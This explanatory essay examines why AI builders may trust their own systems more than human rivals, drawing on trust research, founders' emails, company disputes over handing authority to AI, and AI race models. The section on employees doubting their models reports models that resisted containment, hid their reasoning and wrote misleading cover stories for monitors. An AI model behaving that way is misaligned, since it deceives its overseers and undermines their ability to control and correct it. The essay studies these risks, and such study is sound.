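# Why AI builders may trust their own systems more than rival humans

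## What does it mean to trust a machine more than a rival?

In *AI and the Paradox of Trust* (2025), the historian Yuval Noah Harari reports that people who lead AI development distrust their human competitors but expect to be able to trust the AI they are building. He calls this the paradox of trust. Together, the two beliefs give developers a reason to move fast, since building AI before a ruthless rival does looks safer if they expect their own system to behave well. But if that system behaves badly, building it first only brings the harm sooner.

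Harari gave the talk in Beijing on 24 March 2025, at a symposium of the China Development Forum. He said he routinely asks AI leaders two questions. The first is why they are moving so fast despite the risks. Almost all of them, he said, reply that they would prefer to be careful, but that if they slowed down and their competitors did not, the most ruthless people would end up dominating the world. He then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are developing, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the same people assure him that they can.

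Harari thinks trusting AI more than human rivals may be a very big mistake. People have thousands of years of experience with other people. They know a good deal about human psychology, including the craving for power and the forces that keep it in check, and they have learned to extend trust from bands of a few dozen to nations of more than a billion. They have almost no experience with AI. Developers have made only the first prototypes, which can already lie, manipulate and adopt goals that nobody foresaw, and no one knows what will happen when millions of superintelligent agents deal with humans or with one another. Harari argues that even if developers design a system to be safe, the original design does not settle what it becomes, because he counts a machine as AI only if it can learn and change by itself.

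Harari draws too broad a conclusion from people's long experience with other humans. That experience makes their estimates of others' trustworthiness better informed, but not necessarily higher, and much of the history of ruthless competitors is discouraging. A builder (a person or company that develops an AI system) could accept everything Harari says about the thin record on AI and still have good evidence against trusting a particular rival. His argument is a stronger objection to the builder's confidence in the machine than to the builder's distrust of the rival.

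All of this comes from Harari's reports of conversations, not a survey, and the story varies between tellings. In Beijing he named no one and gave no count. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, a conversation held in California in October 2024, he said "most" leaders agreed that slowing down would be good, "maybe after an hour or two of discussion", and on trusting AI they told him "we think we can figure that out". In Tokyo, eight days before the Beijing talk, he named OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu as companies whose people he questions. In the write-up of that event, Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*, only "some people" blame their competitors, but the answer on trusting AI is simply "Yes". In the California version, leaders expect engineers to solve an open problem, whereas in the Tokyo version they already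 trust a machine that does not exist yet. The talks show that some AI leaders probably speak this way, but they are weak evidence of how many do. Builders' own public statements are a better source.

### Trust and reliance

The paradox depends largely on what "trust" means. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something important to you, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. *Trust Us* combines the two definitions by treating willingness to be vulnerable as the result of weighing that attitude against perceived risk. Under either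 definition, trusting an agent means accepting vulnerability to it because you expect it to act well.

Reliance means acting on a system's output or delegating to it, whatever one feels about it, and it often does not match trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that someone may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) observe that many programmers use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people said they preferred automated aids, yet rejected them more often than human ones. A company that hands important work to its own model is therefore relying on it, but may be doing so because it trusts the model or simply because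 it is trying to keep up.

Racing is a poor measure of distrust for a similar reason. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person takes a risk on someone only when trust exceeds the perceived risk. If control of the world is at stake, a builder might trust a rival fairly well and still refuse to rely on the rival's promise and slow down.

Because of the clause about monitoring and control, cooperation alone doesn't show trust. Mayer and colleagues note that an employee can cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager will punish any betrayal. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody wants to bring him any. By this standard, builders who feel safe with their AI because they can test it, watch it and switch it off are relying on control, not trust. They don't have that control over a rival.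 But Harari's question is about superintelligent systems, and today's controls might not work on those. If those controls fail, builders can rely only on trust in the strict sense.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three beliefs about the other party. Ability is competence in a given domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursues profit at all costs therefore lacks integrity in this sense, unless that person accepts the principle.

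Each belief can be strong while the others are weak. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a manager who is brilliant and honest but has no attachment to a junior employee. The employee would be unwise to confess a mistake to this manager, because the manager might use the information to benefit the company at the employee's expense.

Rivals in AI are a similar case. Nobody in Harari's story doubts the competitors' ability, which is what makes them alarming, and the word "ruthless" describes their motives. Distrust between states also centres on motives. *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025) defines trust in international relations as positive expectations about another party's intentions, commitments and actions, and describes China and the United States as suspicious of each other's intentions. When the same leaders say they can trust their own AI, they may mean that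 it works and does what they tell it. If so, a builder can distrust a rival's intentions and trust an AI's competence and obedience without contradiction.

Obedience is hard to classify because it is neither skill nor goodwill, but Lee and See offer a way to place it. For machines, they replace ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). They argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. An ordinary user who trusts a machine's purpose is therefore trusting a stranger's motives, while a builder is trusting its own, so part of its trust in the AI is trust in itself.

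The main dispute is whether that reasoning carries over from autopilots to superintelligence. Lee and See had in mind machines without "truly autonomous behavior", but Harari insists that AI is an agent that makes decisions and invents ideas. If he is right, the designer's good intentions are not enough, and a builder needs something like benevolence or integrity in the machine itself. Some philosophers think machines have neither. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on Annette Baier and Karen Jones, for whom trusting someone means counting on their goodwill and not just their dependable habits, and argues that AI systems have no goodwill towards anyone. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) makes the milder claim that the concept of ability applies reasonably well to software, while benevolence and integrity fit badly. Baltes and colleagues report that others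 defend the idea of trusting AI and adapt theories of trust to accommodate it. Whether "trust" is the right word matters little for the builder, because a system without goodwill can still pursue a goal, and its builder is just as much at risk if that goal is the wrong one.

The two kinds of trust also involve different tasks. Mayer and colleagues argue that "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until someone adds "to do what?" The leaders Harari describes doubt that a rival would hold back if they themselves did, but they believe that their own AI would behave as they intend. These tasks differ in their stakes and in the chances to check the outcome. A *trust gap*, the difference between a builder's trust in its own AI and its trust in rival humans, is meaningful only when the task is the same for both. The comparison should be whether a builder would rather give the same power, with the same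 oversight, to its own AI or to the people who run the other company.

### Three comparisons

Even with the task held fixed, Harari's pair of questions changes two things at once. It moves from humans to machines, and from "theirs" to "ours". Three comparisons often run together here:

- **Own AI against rival humans.** This is the trust gap itself, and the comparison in Harari's story.
- **Own AI against the rival's AI.** The argument for racing depends heavily on this one, since the feared outcome is a world in which the competitor's system wins. A builder who trusts its own AI and distrusts the competitor's has no general faith in machines. It has faith in its own engineering, or its own motives.
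- **Own AI against its own staff.** Here both parties are on the builder's side, so any preference for the AI is closer to a preference for machines over people. It shows up when a company decides whether an AI agent or an employee should have access to something valuable.

A hypothetical builder rates, from 0 to 10, its willingness to hand over an important decision. It gives its own staff 8, its own AI 6, the rival's staff 3 and the rival's AI 1. The trust gap between its own AI and the rival's staff is three points in the AI's favour. A general preference for machines cannot explain this gap, because the builder trusts the staff more than the AI at each company.

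Lee and See describe a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump. Some were told they could delegate to an automatic controller and others to another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' trust was more closely related to their decision to delegate when they knew they were dealing with a machine. With the supposed human, the decision also depended on how they believed others saw them, and they delegated more when they thought they seemed untrustworthy. People apparently decide whether to rely on a machine differently from how they decide whether to rely on a person, even when both perform identically.

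Researchers often report the results of trust experiments as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If people rate a machine's advice at 60 on average and a person's at 55, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5.

### Calibration

Whether a trust gap is warranted depends on calibration, which Lee and See define as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and put the benefits at risk. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI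 Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test calibration by varying how trustworthy a tool is and measuring whether users' reliance changes with it. Nobody can run that test on a superintelligent system that does not exist, or on a competitor whose character they cannot vary.

Builders also express trust as probabilities, which are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted. If a builder gives each of 100 releases a 2% chance of serious failure, it should expect about two failures. If six fail, the true rate looks closer to 6%, three times the estimate. This could be bad luck, but if the releases were independent and the 2% figure were right, the chance of six or more failures would be less than 2%.

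Now suppose the builder estimates the same 2% chance that its first superintelligent system will escape control, and a critic estimates 20%. There is only one trial, with no similar earlier cases to check the estimates against. If the system stays under control, the result favours the builder by a factor of only about 1.2, because the builder gave that outcome 98% and the critic gave it 80%. If the system escapes, the result favours the critic by a factor of ten. Even that would not prove the builder's estimate wrong, since 2% events sometimes happen, and the evidence would come too late to be of much use.

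People can examine the basis for the estimate beforehand. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which matches how trustworthy the other party really is, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Someone can trust to the right degree by luck, or rely on strong evidence that turns out to be forged. A builder's record on ordinary releases can help justify trust, but controlling a superintelligence is not much like releasing a chatbot, and Mayer and colleagues warn that judgements of ability may not carry over between dissimilar tasks.

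A trust gap can be the wrong size because a builder misjudges its AI, its rival, or both. A builder might be 95% confident that its AI would use great power acceptably and 40% confident that a rival would, a gap of 55 points. If the AI deserves only 70%, the builder trusts it too much, and the gap should be 30 points. If the AI deserves 95% but the rival deserves 75%, the builder trusts the rival too little, and the gap should be 20 points. If the AI deserves 70% and the rival 75%, the builder should trust the rival slightly more than the AI. These errors need different remedies, because harder testing of the AI will not correct an unfair view of a competitor, and an agreement that both sides can verify will not make an unreliable system safe. The gap can also be the right size when both estimates are wrong. A builder who puts its AI at 95% and its rival at 75%, when they deserve 60% and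 40%, has the correct gap but trusts both far too much.

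## Do the people who build AI trust it more than they trust their rivals?

AI builders' own statements support the part of Harari's story about distrusting rivals much better than the part about trusting AI. Leaders of AI companies have feared one another for more than a decade, and described some of those fears in private emails that later came out in a lawsuit. Clear statements of trust in AI are rarer, and leaders usually attach conditions to them. Many employees doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest models.

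### What OpenAI's founders feared

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began partly as an attempt to get ahead of Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this email among many from the two men's legal fight.

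By February 2016 Musk was worried mainly about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He told Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if a laboratory with a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. He feared what DeepMind's leaders would do with success but didn't doubt its ability, writing in the same email that it was obviously making major progress. Two years later Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, told him there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed down Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Musk replied that he doubted he could do so in a meaningful way, according to court documents quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

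Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who reported directly to Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about the lab "absolute rubbish". He and his colleagues were "simply scientists", he wrote in a statement that appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He had a reputation to defend, but he also knew DeepMind from the inside. The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared, but not of what Hassabis intended.

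The founders distrusted each other too. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Brockman and his fellow founder Ilya Sutskever warned Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they didn't want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. In the same email they told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive or whether AGI was really his main motive. OpenAI published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) to answer Musk's lawsuit, so it had an interest in choosing messages that made Musk look bad. The doubts about Altman are harder to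 explain that way. Brockman and Sutskever seem to have feared anyone who might control AGI alone, whether a competitor or a partner.

The founders wrote less about whether AI itself would deserve trust. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker, saying that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. This plan for safety doesn't require much trust in any single AI, but it depends on spreading the technology widely. However, Sutskever had already written in January that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

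Brockman sounded more confident in January 2018. He told Musk that OpenAI's team believed "we uniquely are on trajectory to solving safety (at least in broad strokes)" within three years. This is the closest the emails come to the second half of Harari's paradox, and "uniquely" makes it a comparison with rivals as well. But Brockman was expressing confidence in OpenAI's engineers, who had not yet solved the problem. He also called for more work on controlling AI and warned that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

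### Newer rivals

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published a more general version of Altman's 2015 reasoning. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This argument compares developers, so someone could accept it while thinking that every frontier model is dangerous, as long as they believed less careful companies would build worse ones.

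Builders also cite rival states. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, commenting, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He suggested this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, do its AI research and hardware work as a for-profit from 2018, and later become a government project. When OpenAI published these emails in December 2024, it added that the United States had to remain the global leader in AI.

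In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS that democracies might one day need weapons that operate without human control if their enemies fielded them first. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cites the remark as an example of Amodei's willingness to let humans step back. It is also an example of distrust between people increasing reliance on machines. A government could deploy such weapons even if it thought they were unreliable, because it was more afraid of facing an enemy's weapons without having its own.

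### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Mills's article, which the news site Axios published on 25 November 2026, contains the most direct recent evidence about trust in AI. People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

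That comparison makes the trust depend on evidence, which is more cautious than the simple "yes" in one of Harari's versions. But it works much better for driving than for government. Cars make enormous numbers of similar trips, and a regulator can count the crashes. A society that hands authority over its economy to an AI has no such record, and may not be able to take that authority back if the result is bad.

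Executives at other companies rejected the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", and at a conference the same month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued in public for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. A company that fully trusted its model would have less need for that training, but Anthropic still has to trust that the training worked.

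Amodei denied the view that critics attributed to him. Castro (2026), in *Newsweek*'s *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting. Castro reports that Amodei pointed to essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

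Those remarks mostly fit the distinction. In February Amodei told *The New York Times* that where lives or safety are at stake, people should want to let AI take over. He has also said there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. He trusts AI to do particular jobs, with a limit that doesn't depend on how good the AI becomes. One passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well. It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, which is closer to governing than to driving a car. He offered this as a possibility, though, and added that the AI's choices could derive from human values.

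In his reply, Amodei also accused unnamed rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He said they repeat slogans about human control without making their products any different. This is distrust of rivals' integrity, though much milder than Musk's fear of a dictatorship.

Nobody in this dispute publicly defended what Harari says leaders tell him. That counts somewhat against his account, but executives have reasons to sound more doubtful about AI in public than in private. Mills reports that some AI leaders dislike talk of a handover because they fear it will feed a public backlash, and Amodei was writing a week after Anthropic sold shares to the public.

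People can also expect AI to take over without trusting it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people "don't always think it's good". Musk, who now runs the rival company xAI, expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors" and has backed technology to enhance the human brain so that people keep some advantage.

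### Employees who doubt their own models

A day before the dispute broke out, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described very different opinions inside the same companies. Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, it reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

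Some of these employees distrust both their companies' models and their own bosses. Besides doubting the models' competence, they worry about what more capable models could do. The models have recently made breakthroughs in mathematics that shocked researchers, and one researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become.

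Both companies answered by promising caution. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. It also said it might slow down or hold back, even if doing so hurt the company. Its spokesperson added that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company vouched for the models that worried its staff.

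Some leaders have sounded alarmed. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to limit AI development across the industry. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead quoted an essay by Amodei to warn that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported further warnings that month.

Axios's sources are not a random sample. Worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones, and "many employees" could mean dozens or thousands. The report of a consensus among some Anthropic staff in favour of a handover has the same weakness. The two reports are also compatible. An employee might believe that people should eventually hand decisions to a superintelligence shown to be safe, and also that current models are not yet safe enough to release.

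### Handing research to AI agents

Companies might show more trust in AI through what they let it do than through what they say about it. By that measure, they appear to trust it a great deal, and more every month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, estimates how often AI agents complete research tasks staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

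Coding agents' success also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Anthropic also delegates heavily to Claude. The Straits Times reports that, according to the company, Claude had written over 90% of its codebase by September. By Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index relies partly on ratings that Claude generated.

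None of this requires much trust, because delegating can save time even when an agent usually fails. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and that giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher notices and does the whole task by hand. With a 46% success rate, the average time is 0.5 + (0.54 × 3), or about 2.1 hours, which saves nearly an hour. At a 25% success rate, delegating saves 15 minutes, and it breaks even at one in six.

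The calculation changes if the check can miss something serious. Suppose one delegated task in 100 introduces a hidden flaw that takes 500 hours to repair. Repairs would then average five hours per task, far more than the time saved, and a sensible researcher would stop delegating. Whether to delegate therefore depends heavily on how well people can catch and undo mistakes. Researchers will delegate whether they trust the agent or merely trust the checks, so delegation is weak evidence of trust in the agent. Good monitoring also removes much of the vulnerability that trust, in Mayer and colleagues' sense, involves.

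OpenAI says people supervise its AI systems. In a September post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said people still set research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". More than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and most users delegated sparingly and hesitantly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company maintained in November that "humans are still central to AI development". Researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

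One result does compare AI with people directly. For its report, OpenAI surveyed 101 people about how many colleagues they would hypothetically give up to use frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team, according to The Rundown AI. This is a clear preference for the company's AI over some of its own staff. But it shows how useful the respondents find the agents, not how much they trust them, since people can value a tool highly and still check everything it does. It also has no bearing on rivals, because no company would let them into its codebase, however honest they were.

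Delegating work to AI is stronger evidence of trust when people supervise it less. For more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak number of agents running at once averaged at least four, and the agents' total running time per researcher had grown elevenfold. Someone running four agents can't watch each of them closely. If a company knows that its checks will miss things and expands the work anyway, it makes itself vulnerable to its AI. But it may do so out of fear of falling behind rather than trust.

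### Who holds both beliefs

Harari's paradox is real only if the same person distrusts rivals and trusts the AI. Brockman in 2018 seems to come closest, since he had agreed that Hassabis might create a dictatorship and believed that only OpenAI was on course to solve safety. The Anthropic employees who favour handing authority to superintelligence trust the AI, but Axios did not report what they think of rival companies. Amodei distrusts his competitors' sincerity and would trust AI with many tasks, but he says he would not let it govern. Many other employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their own strongest models, so they don't fit the pattern. Harari's private conversations remain the main evidence that leaders commonly hold both beliefs as strongly as he describes.

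There is much better evidence that leaders, at least, hold a weaker belief, which is that AI is dangerous and their own company will handle it more responsibly than the others. This is mostly trust in themselves, and in their eyes it is enough to justify a race. A leader who thinks their company has a 60% chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and a rival 40%, will want to build it first, even while finding both numbers frightening. But that reasoning works only if hurrying doesn't lower the 60%.

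## Can it be reasonable to trust your own AI over a human rival?

A builder can trust its own AI more than a human rival without being biased, because it controls the AI and can learn much more about it. It chooses what to train the system on and which behaviour to reward. It can test copies of the system in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, and retrain the system or switch it off if the results are bad. It can't test or control the head of another company in these ways, and has only public statements, past behaviour and rumour to go on. The rival also has an obvious motive to compete and another to sound careful.

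This difference in evidence can justify a large gap in trust. Suppose a builder starts out thinking that its AI and its rival each have a 30% chance of behaving terribly if they gain great power. The builder then gives the AI a set of tests that a safe system always passes and a dangerous one passes 26% of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to (0.30 × 0.26) / (0.30 × 0.26 + 0.70), or about 10%. The rival stays at 30% because the builder has no such test for people. The builder can now reasonably trust its AI more, even though it started with no preference for machines.

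### If someone will build it anyway

Anthropic's case for working at the frontier depends on the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. On this view, nobody can prevent powerful AI, and a builder can only influence who builds it, so it should compare its own AI with the rival's rather than with an ideal of safety.

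Anthropic applies the same reasoning to pausing development in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The company warns that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened.

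The argument holds only if builders differ in ways that matter. Anthropic thinks they do, and says democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules for everyone else. Someone who expects superintelligent AI to escape control no matter who builds it has no reason to care who finishes first.

### When building beats pausing

In a simple hypothetical case, a builder and one rival can each develop superintelligent AI. Whoever builds it first is certain to win, a mutual pause is harmless, and all disasters are equally bad. The builder thinks its own AI has a 10% chance of failing and the rival's AI has a 15% chance. If the rival's AI works, the builder thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival will misuse it. By these estimates, the total risk from the rival is 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.32, or 32%.

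If the builder goes ahead, the risk is 10%. If it pauses, the risk is 32% multiplied by the chance that the rival doesn't pause. Building is therefore safer unless the chance that the rival pauses exceeds 1 − (0.10 / 0.32), or about 69%. If that chance is 50%, pausing carries a 16% risk, so the builder should go ahead.

Now suppose the builder has misjudged its own AI, and the true risk is 25%. The threshold falls to about 22%, and at even odds the builder is accepting a 25% risk of disaster to avoid a 16% one. The builder was right about the rival, and right that its own AI was safer than a victory for the rival, but an error of 15 points about its own system was enough to make its decision wrong.

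The example also favors the builder because it leaves out the chance that the builder would misuse a working AI. OpenAI's founders didn't rule that out for one another. If the builder is as likely as the rival to misuse its AI, the risk of building rises from 0.10 to 0.28 and the threshold falls to 12.5%, even with the original estimate of technical failure.

The threshold also depends on other assumptions. If building gives only an even chance of winning, the risk of going ahead is halfway between 0.10 and 0.32, and the threshold is about 34%. If a mutual pause carries a 5% risk, perhaps because a third builder could use the time to catch up, the threshold rises to about 81%. A pause is less likely to succeed with more rivals, since all of them have to stop. If each of three rivals independently has an 80% chance of pausing, all three will pause about half the time. More builders also make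 it more likely that someone goes ahead because of an unusually optimistic estimate.

Hurrying may also push the builder's own risk above 10%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer stays safe as long as the capability it has reached is below the level it can handle safely. Racing leaves less time to study systems at each level and gives developers a reason to move people and AI labour from safety to capabilities.

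### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model what happens when *n* teams, all facing this temptation, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. When *μ* is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions.

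The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams don't care who succeeds when enmity is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1. The builder in the example above, who expects a rival to misuse a working AI 20% of the time, has an enmity of 0.2.

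In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing to another team is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. But the team might have won anyway, so the cut also adds *ε*/*n* to its risk of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams take full precautions if *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more. With two teams, maximum enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

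The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually raises it too, which is a problem for the "someone will build it anyway" argument, because a careful company that joins the race adds another team. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

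More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting precautions, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. The danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

The teams in this model also know exactly how dangerous their AIs are, because the model leaves out uncertainty about safety, and they gamble anyway. Better self-knowledge, which would fix the error in the worked example, therefore wouldn't end this race. The teams would do much better by cooperating. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model to promises to share extreme profits, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff when all capabilities are public. For two teams with maximum enmity and *μ*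 = 1, that payoff is 1/6, compared with 1/2 if both took full precautions.

### Models in which rivals can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once. In later models, competitors can watch each other and respond, which changes the finding about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. When the risk is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone). At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms can restrain themselves.

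When the firms hide new capabilities until release, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other notices. So secrecy is dangerous in this model, although it was protective in the older one. The newer assumption fits AI companies better, since they compete for years and can change course when a rival does. *To regulate or not* (2019) had already modeled a race over many rounds, in which teams that skip precautions might get caught and earn nothing.

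*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also finds a range of risk in which players can settle into either safe or unsafe play. In its simplest game, where each of two players is either always safe or always unsafe, this happens when the maximum chance of disaster is between about 52% and 92%. Below that range, unsafe play is the only equilibrium, and above it, safe play is. In the experiment, falling behind pushed players toward unsafe choices.

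In that middle region, the builder's choice depends on whether it trusts its rival. In the worked example, the builder should pause if the rival is certain to pause, because building would add a 10% risk without any benefit. It should build only if it expects the rival to build. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the usual comparison, but in a true prisoner's dilemma each side does best by racing whatever the other does, so trusting the rival wouldn't help. Profit and power can turn the example into a prisoner's dilemma by making victory attractive even against a rival who has stopped.

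Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strong that pull might be. His model follows three labs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Racing labs get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under a common rule on research spending take 69 months with a 4.1% chance. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the comparison is more useful than either figure. Most of the extra speed comes from the contest for commercial leadership. As in the 2013 model, more labs make the race worse, but in Gan's model openness helps, because if every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace.

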